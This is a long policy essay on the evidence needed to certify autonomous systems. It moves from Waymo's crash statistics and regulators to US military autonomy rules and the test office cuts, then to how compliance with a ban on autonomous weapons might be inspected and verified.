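By restricting where its taxis drive, Waymo reduced the number of situations that its safety evidence had to cover. The taxis drive only on roads that the company has already mapped, Quartz (2026) reports, and until recently they did not carry passengers on freeways. None of Waymo's established cities gets much snow. But the roads within the area can change. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways, which it had previously judged safe enough, in Phoenix and other cities so that it could fix how its cars handled construction sites. NHTSA's data listed no Waymo crash at a freeway construction site in Phoenix, so Waymo had found the problem by some means other than a crash there.

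Releasing the service in stages limited the harm a mistake could cause. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Even if its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused about 0.1 deaths on average in their first million miles. A million miles is also enough to detect a very high injury rate, though it provides almost no information about the death rate. The method depends on the company stopping promptly when something looks wrong and on each new city being similar to the previous ones.

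Simulation can supply many more miles, including dangerous ones. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which the surrounding traffic behaves naturally instead of following a fixed list of situations. Its developers used it to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, a freely available driving program. In about 6,000 trials, the program crashed once every 240 miles on average, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The test did not cover the cameras and other sensors, because the simulator gave the program the exact position of every other vehicle. Simulators are good at revealing failures this frequent, but to show that a program matches human drivers, a simulator would also have to reproduce rare events about as often as they happen on real roads. That can be checked only against a great deal of real driving.

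Scenario tests concentrate on situations known to be dangerous. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each crash with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In other tests, the company compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. But human crashes include only situations that people handled badly, so tests based on them cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

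In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, after updating its cars. Two human drivers would probably not have made the same error in a row, but every car in a fleet runs the same program. The statistics above treat crashes as separate accidents, but a fault that many cars share can cause several at once.

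Waymo combines its evidence in a safety case, whose main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company considers hazards from the vehicle, its driving and the operation around it, and sets criteria that each new version must meet before release. The argument depends on the list of hazards being complete and the criteria being strict enough, and in most of the United States no authority has to agree that they are. After release, Waymo uses the crash record to check whether its approval process works.

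### New software and old miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software and several years of hardware. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that studies of earlier safety features such as automatic braking also combined different products. The total is weighted toward recent driving, with about 37% of the miles dating from the first half of 2026. Still, the figures are an average across past versions, so they don't directly measure the safety of the version now carrying passengers.

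Suppose that Waymo replaced its software every month. At 4 million miles a week, each version would drive about 17 million miles:

- At Waymo's present rate, a version would have about 12 injury crashes, compared with 65 for human drivers. If an update doubled the rate to 23, the company would probably notice within the month.
- Human drivers would have between 3 and 4 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If the new version had none, this would be just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse than they are.
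- Human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths, so a month without one would mean almost nothing.

For the rarest outcomes, Waymo therefore needs a reason to think that miles driven by earlier software versions are still evidence about the current one. It can run each new version through the same simulations and scenarios as the last, which shows that the update has not broken anything those tests cover. It also argues that an approval process that has produced safe versions will continue to do so. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to judging software by its developers' past success applies here, because even many miles of driving may cover only a few releases.

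Makers of other critical systems avoid the problem by not changing those systems. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, notes that aircraft makers buy enough microprocessors for about 50 years of production, because certification covers the exact hardware. He argues that carmakers who update their software every month break the rules that certification standards are built on. But if Waymo had left its software unchanged after the two crashes with the pickup truck, it would have kept the error as well as the old evidence.

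### What the evidence cost

Waymo does not publish what it has spent on building and testing its software, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of the two costs. The cost of RAND's tests is easier to estimate. A safety driver who costs $30 an hour and averages 25 miles per hour adds $1.20 to each mile, not counting the car. At that rate, the 275 million miles needed to show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do would cost $330 million in wages, provided nobody died during the test. The 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would cost about $13 billion. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in October 2024 to pay for everything it does, so it might have been able to afford the first test. The second would have cost more than twice what it raised, and would have taken too long anyway.

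Once the service opened, passengers began paying for the miles. Waymo's crash record is a by-product of selling taxi rides, so in that sense the evidence cost the company little. But other road users bore some of the risk, since they shared the streets with cars whose safety nobody had yet measured.

An accountant could not separate the cost of building a driverless taxi from the cost of testing it, because one trip can serve both purposes. On a single trip, a car may earn a fare, record a strange junction that engineers use to improve the software, and add ten miles to the safety record. If all test driving counts as certification, the ratio of certification cost to development cost is high. If it all counts as development, the ratio may be close to zero. The trip belongs in both accounts, because it adds to the safety record and engineers would have needed it to build the system even if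 no one had asked for proof of safety.

### What regulators ask for

No major regulator requires a company to demonstrate its death rate before carrying passengers. US federal law does not require any prior approval. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none of these standards covers how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

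California requires driverless taxi companies to hold permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. The state can intervene quickly by suspending a permit. In October 2023, the department suspended permits held by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

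Britain has chosen a standard closer to the one Waymo's critics want. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must get its vehicles authorised and is legally responsible for how they drive. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and has allowed for pilot services before then. Assessors will first have to decide how often careful and competent drivers crash, and Waymo says nobody has that figure.

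Many other countries approve vehicle types under UN rules. The existing regulation, from 2020, covers cars that keep to their lane on motorways with a driver ready to take over. In early 2026, a UN working party sent a much broader draft regulation to its parent body for a vote. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

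Such monitoring needs better data than American regulators now collect. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its miles voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. Because this requires no mileage, it can include every company that reports. But the mix would stay the same if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type.

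## Military autonomy and the rival that does not certify

Waymo and its competitors answer to the same regulators, but an air force prepares to fight countries that make their own rules. The U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, and his team studied which technologies the service should develop over the next two decades. Their report, *Technology Horizons* (2010), argued that a careful military could be at a disadvantage against such countries.

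Dahm's team found chiefly that far greater use of autonomous systems could bring "potentially enormous" gains in capability and also save on staff. Engineers could already build such systems, but they could test only an insignificant fraction of the possible inputs. The team called the systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" and, in all but fairly trivial uses, "uncertifiable". Potential adversaries might field them without certification and gain an "asymmetric advantage". The team proposed that the Air Force lead research into new methods of verification.

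This is the strongest reading of "costs more", in which no known method is good enough at any price. The study's summary does not compare the cost of certifying with the cost of building. *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems* quotes the study but makes the point about spending, saying that the burden of verification becomes "more cost and time prohibitive" as autonomy grows. The Department of Defense (2018) stayed closer to the study's wording in a testing strategy that called the full testing of autonomous systems "increasingly infeasible".

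### Accepting a tiny risk

In an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011), Dahm said that testing every possible case was "out of the question" and that the Air Force would have to redefine what it meant by an adequately verified system. If it accepted "a tiny amount of risk", he said, the problem would become "much more manageable".

The formula for failure-free testing shows why. The number of trials depends on the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out, and not on how many inputs are possible, as long as the trials resemble real use. At 95% confidence, it is three divided by the rate:

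| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 engagements | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Any failure at all | No finite number is enough |

A drone that could encounter a billion billion situations needs the same 3,000 trials as one that could encounter a million. The "near-infinite" number of inputs is therefore decisive only if a military wants certainty or extremely rare failures. An army could afford 300 live trials of a cheap drone, and perhaps 3,000 if it ran most of them in simulation.

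The condition about real use is hard to meet in war, because an enemy chooses many of the inputs. Suppose that one camera image in 10,000 makes a drone mistake a decoy for a tank. In 3,000 random trials, there is only about a one-in-four chance that the fault appears even once. An enemy who discovers the pattern that causes it can paint that pattern on every decoy, and the drone will then fail in almost every engagement. Airliner software has to handle storms and worn sensors, but nobody chooses those conditions to trigger its bugs. A failure rate measured under random conditions can therefore be much lower than the rate against an opponent who studies the weapon.

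### Four premises

The claim that a military which certifies its weapons will lose out to one that doesn't depends on four premises:

1. Autonomy gives a military advantage.
2. A country can have that advantage without certification.
3. Rivals will forgo certification.
4. Forgoing it costs them less than delay costs the side that certifies.

Much of the early support for the military value of autonomy came from people who were asking for money to develop it. In testimony to Congress, the U.S. Air Force (2015) listed expected benefits including smaller crews, longer range and faster action in time-critical operations. Dahm said that a "substantial" increase in research funding was due to go entirely to the areas his study identified.

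The war in Ukraine provides better evidence, though for a modest kind of autonomy. Both armies jam the radio links that drones depend on, and a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch may still hit its target after losing contact. But an operator has usually chosen the target beforehand. Dahm's team thought the Air Force could certify relatively low levels of autonomy, so a careful military need not give up this advantage. The team's worry about rivals assumes that high levels of autonomy add a large further advantage over low ones, which self-steering drones do not show.

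A rival that skips only the formal approval of an autonomous weapon loses little military advantage, because a certificate doesn't change what the weapon can do. But the work behind the certificate also finds faults, as the proof of seL4 did. A rival that skips this work gets its weapon sooner, but with the faults still in it, and an enemy may find them first.

### What China and Russia require

There is very little public evidence of what China and Russia require before they field an autonomous weapon. American officials mostly assert that rivals are less careful. Dahm's team wrote only that adversaries "may be willing" to do without certifiable verification. President Trump went further in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), stating that competitors deploy AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum does not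 name any country or cite any case.

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" fully autonomous systems. This warning concerns what rivals can build, and they could make rapid progress in AI while still testing their weapons thoroughly.

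One reason to expect rivals to be less strict is that a government that faces no independent courts, legislature or press suffers less political damage from an accident. But generals in any country want weapons that hit the enemy and spare their own troops, and an authoritarian government has its own reasons to fear weapons that act unpredictably. Such a government would most likely test whether a weapon works but put less effort into showing that it is safe for civilians. This would save some, but not all, of the time that certification takes.

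### What a faulty weapon costs its owner

The Patriot air-defence system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a weapon's faults can harm the side that owns it. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to identify and track aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically while soldiers supervise. On 23 March, an American battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on a radar and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

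The soldiers could have stopped the launches, but they had seconds to decide and had been trained to trust the software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, so even a very unlikely error had many chances to occur. The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties. Ruling out that rate by testing would have taken about 60,000 sorties without an error, more than the coalition flew in the war. This calculation is crude because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

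The people killed in the Patriot incidents were on the side that had fielded the weapon, so even a government with no concern for enemy civilians has a reason to test such weapons. The US Army had already been testing and using the Patriot for years. The incidents do not prove that using it was a mistake, because the batteries also engaged nine ballistic missiles, any of which might have killed many people.

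Whether skipping certification makes sense depends on how long a weapon will be useful. Suppose a weapon will be useful for 20 years and certification takes two of them. Waiting for certification gives up a tenth of the weapon's useful life. If the weapon is fielded at once, undiscovered faults destroy some of its value through friendly fire, failed missions and enemy tricks. If war is equally likely in every year, skipping certification is better only when the faults destroy less than a tenth of the weapon's value. The general condition is *f* < *T*/*H*, where *f* is the share of value that faults destroy, *T* is the time certification takes and *H* is the weapon's useful life.

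If certification takes two years and a war will be decided in that time, *T*/*H* is 1, and the army should field anything that does more good than harm. The same reasoning applies to a drone that the enemy will learn to defeat within months, since it would be obsolete before it was certified. Ukraine is in both situations, fighting for its survival with drones whose designers keep changing them as the Russian army adapts. Its experience is a good argument for approving cheap, short-lived drones quickly in wartime, but a much weaker one for rushing the approval of a combat aircraft that a country at peace expects to keep for decades.

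This simplified rule assumes that certification finds every fault and that soldiers and engineers never fix one in service. In practice they do fix faults, which makes early fielding more attractive. But a weapon that fires on the wrong country's ship could start a war, and the damage would far exceed the value of the weapon. A rival's decision also matters, because the two years of waiting do more harm if the rival has the weapon during that time.

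A fair count of faults would also include only the harm that autonomous weapons add to what people already cause. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, when a satellite-guided bomb dropped from an aircraft killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. People had chosen the wrong target. The article uses such cases to argue for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead of meaningful human control, which is more commonly demanded. If its argument is right, certification matters more as human control decreases, and a military that drops both has no safeguard left against this kind of error.

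### What the United States requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so a newer version may replace some of the rules below.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes is unchanged from the earlier version. Developers must put weapons through rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, which must provide "sufficient confidence" of three things:

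- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it breaks off or asks an operator.
- It is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

Unlike the rules for airliners, the policy does not put a number on "sufficient confidence". It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the department's research leadership to develop. In effect, officials can accept Dahm's "tiny amount of risk", but nobody outside the department can tell how much they have accepted. The requirement about adaptive enemies is also demanding. Random trials cannot satisfy it, so testers have to play the enemy and search for inputs that make the weapon fail.

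Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change beyond what the earlier approval covers. When developers update software every few weeks, whoever decides which changes are substantial largely determines how often the weapon needs new approval.

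Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. Neither do weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and their targets are objects such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding a base appears to fit this description, although it is the type of weapon that killed three friendly airmen. The rules on verification and testing still apply to exempt weapons, but not to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones, which the directive does not cover.

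In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined how the Air Force tests systems that use AI. It recommended that the Air Force test these systems throughout their lives and put a senior leader in charge of the testing. Both recommendations imply a permanent staff of testers.

### Cutting the test office

The Pentagon has since reduced the staff of the office that checks much of this work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes and reports on whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered most of its civilian posts cut and its contractors dismissed within a week.

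Two Military Times articles, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) and *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), count the testing office's staff differently. The later article draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
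|---|---|---|---|
| All staff in post, against the size Hegseth ordered | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian posts, against the number he ordered | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Authorised civilian posts, against positions in September 2025 | 126 | 45 | 64% |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight, fiscal years 2024 and 2025 | 265 | 173 | 35% |

Some of the 92 programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the list had held between 237 and 266 programmes for the four previous years, and the remaining staff told the GAO that they each now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. The GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report a case in which this had happened.

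Hegseth's memo promised savings of $300 million a year, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon requested for 2027. The armed services run and pay for most tests themselves, so this figure is not the cost of certifying American weapons and can't be used to calculate a cost ratio. But the small saving suggests that money was not the main reason for the cut. Hegseth gave another reason when he announced wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater chance of buying faulty weapons to reduce the chance that soldiers would go without weapons.

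That is the fourth premise adopted as policy. Its weakness is that a faulty weapon is an operational risk too. A battery that shoots down friendly aircraft began as an acquisition problem. Whether speed reduces the total risk depends on the weapon, as the rule about useful life suggests, but Hegseth's principle applies to long-lived and short-lived weapons alike.

### Faster approval

The clearest example of the new approach is a directive on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and legal reviews of weapons should take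 no more than 10 days.

Some of these changes reduce cost without reducing evidence. A second safety review of an unchanged system adds little, and sharing test results between services spreads their cost. The memo also tells officials to grant interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, which resembles the staged certification that Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend. Drones are an urgent threat, and a defence against them may be out of date in a year or two, so *T*/*H* is high. The rule on signed explanations, however, makes refusing a request more work than granting it, even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

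The Pentagon has much larger plans for autonomous weapons in general. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly, cheaply and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. If planners judge success by the price of each drone, a test campaign that costs as much as a thousand drones looks like a loss, even though it would add only 0.1% to the cost of each drone in a fleet of a million.

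President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but also to use rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for this, and asks for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Dahm's team had asked for new methods 16 years earlier.

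The memorandum also limits AI companies' control over military use of their models. Companies must not be able to block, disable or materially change a system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this requirement as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

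A military has good reason not to rely on a weapon that its supplier could switch off in the middle of a war. But a developer that refuses a use for which it has not tested its model is setting a limit similar to a carmaker's operational design domain. If the developer can't set such a limit, the only remaining check is the government's own testing.

### What rivals can see

The public can now see less of that testing. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the test office restricted its annual reports to readers with a Pentagon access card, although the law requires it to publish them online. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a serious concern for autonomous weapons, since an enemy who learns from a published report which conditions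 make a weapon fail can try to create them. Critics, including members of Congress, replied that the reports help get dangerous defects fixed.

The senior reviews were already secret. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had been through one. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no programme needed a review, or perhaps the Pentagon kept several secret.

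A Chinese planner checking whether the United States certifies its autonomous weapons would find a directive that requires tests, but no list of weapons that have passed the directive's reviews. The planner would also find a test office with far fewer staff and no public reports. The planner might reasonably conclude that the United States does not certify these weapons, and shorten China's own tests in response. If American officials heard about the shorter tests, they would have their first real evidence that China was not testing its weapons properly.

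## Checking compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons

Rivals unsure of each other's weapons have sometimes agreed to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles. Those inspections cost far less than the missiles. Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be much harder to check, because a permitted drone and a banned one may differ only in their software.

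### Counting missiles

Treaty verification usually starts with each state declaring its bases and the number of weapons limited by the treaty at each one. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find, then return to some of the bases each year at short notice. They also watch the destruction of surplus weapons and may keep permanent teams at the gates of missile factories. If they suspect that a state is hiding weapons at an undeclared site, they can ask to visit it. Satellites provide monitoring between visits. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) describes these procedures for START, a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating to limit each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads.

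Short-notice visits work even if inspectors see only a few sites. Suppose a state declares 100 bases and keeps extra missiles at five of them. Inspectors who pick 15 bases at random each year have a 56% chance of visiting at least one of the five, and over three years the chance rises to 92%. This assumes the state can't move the missiles away between learning which base the inspectors have picked and their arrival, perhaps nine hours later.

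Negotiators also chose limits they could check. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads, partly because each side could monitor launchers, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A satellite can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are inside.

Nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines were a harder case. Satellites could not easily count them or tell them from conventional ones, and the two countries would not allow inspections. They settled for declaring how many they planned to deploy, up to 880 each. Neither country planned to exceed that number, and the Congressional Budget Office did not expect that anyone could verify it with high confidence.

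### What the inspections cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated what START and four other agreements would cost the United States, in 1990 dollars:

| Agreement | One-time cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear weapons (START) | $410–1,830 million | $100–390 million |
| Conventional forces in Europe | $105–780 million | $25–100 million |
| Nuclear tests (two treaties) | $85–200 million | $50–100 million |
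| Chemical weapons | $45–220 million | $15–70 million |
| Total | $645–3,030 million | $190–660 million |

These figures include the cost of destroying surplus equipment and receiving foreign inspectors. The office expected the agreements to reduce US military spending by about $9.2 billion a year. If the one-time costs are spread over START's intended 15 years, checking and compliance together equal 2.5% to 9% of that saving. These costs were an even smaller share of the cost of the arsenals, since both countries would keep most of their weapons.

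The estimates leave out satellites, one of the most capable of which cost around $1.5 billion by unofficial accounts. But the United States already used satellites for other intelligence work, and the office thought the treaties were unlikely to lead to many more. Early experience suggested that the lower estimates were more accurate. The GAO later put the American cost of the treaty on conventional forces at more than $134 million for its first three years, compared with about $180 million implied by the low end of the range.

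The treaties on nuclear tests were poor value by comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union had apparently kept their underground tests below 150 kilotons for about 15 years without any formal policing. *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) pointed out that ratifying the treaties introduced costly inspections but did not change the limit.

Missile inspectors kept inspection costs down by counting a state's missiles without checking whether they worked or how they would behave in a war. Counting would not be enough to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons, because inspectors cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous without examining how it behaves.

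### A silo and a drone

A weapon is easy to check if inspectors can distinguish it from permitted weapons without learning secrets that would help their own side in a war. Political scientists call the difficulty of doing both the transparency–security trade-off. A state will refuse inspections if the least access needed to expose cheating is also enough to weaken it. The Soviet Union refused most on-site inspections for decades because it regarded them as espionage.

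A missile silo and an armed drone differ on both counts:

| | Missile silo | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| What a treaty might limit | The number of silos | The ability to choose and attack a target without a person |
| Can a satellite see it? | Yes | It may see the drone, but not who or what controls it |
| What inspectors must examine | The site | The software, including how it recognises targets |
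| What they might learn | Little beyond a location they already know | How to hide from the drone or deceive it |
| Time needed to break the rule after they leave | Months or years to build another silo | Minutes to load another program |

The last row shows why short-notice visits would not work for drones. The inspectors in the earlier example had a 56% chance of success because the missiles were still there when they arrived. With nine hours' notice, a state can load a permitted program onto every drone at the base, so inspectors have almost no chance of finding a banned program, however many bases they visit.

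Under a treaty that allows "semi-autonomous" weapons, a drone could find, track and rank targets by itself, as long as it waited for an operator's order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as easy as flipping a software switch. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expect states to reject any attempt to do so as far too intrusive. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since most of them have no room for a crew, but it would also ban the remote-controlled drones that armies now depend on.

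Checking a cheap drone could also cost more than the drone itself. START's yearly cost, divided by the other side's 1,600 missiles and bombers, is roughly $60,000 to $240,000 per weapon. That is little for a weapon worth millions of dollars, but it would be at least 120 times the price of a $500 drone. Inspectors could examine a small sample of the drones, but they would find only violations that were still present at the time of inspection.

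### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking each attack instead of each weapon. A state would have to keep evidence that a person had ordered the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not currently always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

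The method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The procedure would work as follows:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack at a console, which works only with physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The console records the commands, what the operator saw and a video of the operator's hands.
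2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of this record and the exact time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
3. The glass box sends the hash and the time to a second box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly check the boxes and copy the hashes. A thief who stole their database would learn nothing useful.
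5. If another state alleges that the weapon acted alone, the organisation asks for the record, calculates its hash and compares the two.

Suppose a drone destroys a lorry at 14:05:12, and the box on the drone holds a hash stamped 14:05:07. If the state's record produces the same hash, nobody has altered the record since the order, and the order came five seconds before the shot. If the box holds no hash, or one stamped after the shot, at 14:05:20, the drone fired without a recorded order.

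A match would show that the record is unaltered and that the console was in contact with the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave the command. A state could also cheat in several ways:

- It could feed staged video and automatic commands into the console. The hash shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but a false record has a valid hash too.
- It could tell operators to approve whatever target the machine suggests. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine, but a video of someone pressing a button doesn't show whether they did so.
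- It could build weapons that it never registers, or remove the boxes when a war begins.
- It could claim that the record was lost. This would look suspicious, but it would not prove a violation.

Drones that explode on impact destroy the box they carry. The console's record would survive, but investigators would have trouble linking it to a particular drone.

Gubrud and Altmann assume that the cost would not be excessive, but do not estimate it. A $100 box would add very little to the price of a combat aircraft, but would raise the price of a $500 drone by a fifth. The organisation would also have to inspect the boxes, and a large army might have hundreds of thousands of them.

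In their summary of the proposal, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records, inspections and ordinary intelligence would make cheating too risky, given its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The war in Ukraine has made some of these benefits less hypothetical. The scheme would allow a drone to follow a target that an operator had chosen before the enemy jammed the radio link, but would forbid it to look for a new target after losing contact. An army that faces heavy jamming may want drones that can do this.

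### The talks in Geneva

Governments have not agreed to anything like these checks. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

A group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It forbids using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require, but does not ban them all. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

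The draft leaves every check to the state that owns the weapon. It says governments should review whether new weapons are legal, test them, including in realistic simulations, and investigate possible violations. It encourages them to share their practices for legal reviews voluntarily, within the limits of military and commercial secrecy. It does not provide for inspectors or reports to other states.

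The experts weakened the text further before they finished. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. Inspections of factories and stockpiles would have needed such a rule. On 3 September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal.

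The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Presenting it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch listed a definition, the existing law, human control, accountability and measures to reduce risk, but no international checks. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard. If each government decides what human control means, inspectors have no common standard for checking compliance.

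In November 2026 the member states met to decide what to do with the report. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But the conference, which ended early on 21 November, agreed only to give the experts two more years to work out an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

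The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

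### Rules that require proof of reliability

The experts still have to decide what kind of rule to write. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a July 2026 draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that states test them in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC calls such requirements essential for meaningful human control. They amount to a demand for certification and would cost as much to meet.

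Suppose a treaty allowed an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target no more than once in 10,000 engagements. To show this at 95% confidence, a state would need 30,000 realistic trials without an error, and might have to repeat them after a major software update. Other states would have to watch the trials or trust the reported result. If they watched, they would learn which conditions make the weapon fail, and the Pentagon has already restricted its own test reports for fear of revealing such weaknesses. A treaty that set no maximum error rate would avoid this problem but would let each government decide how much testing is enough, as the American rules on autonomous weapons do.

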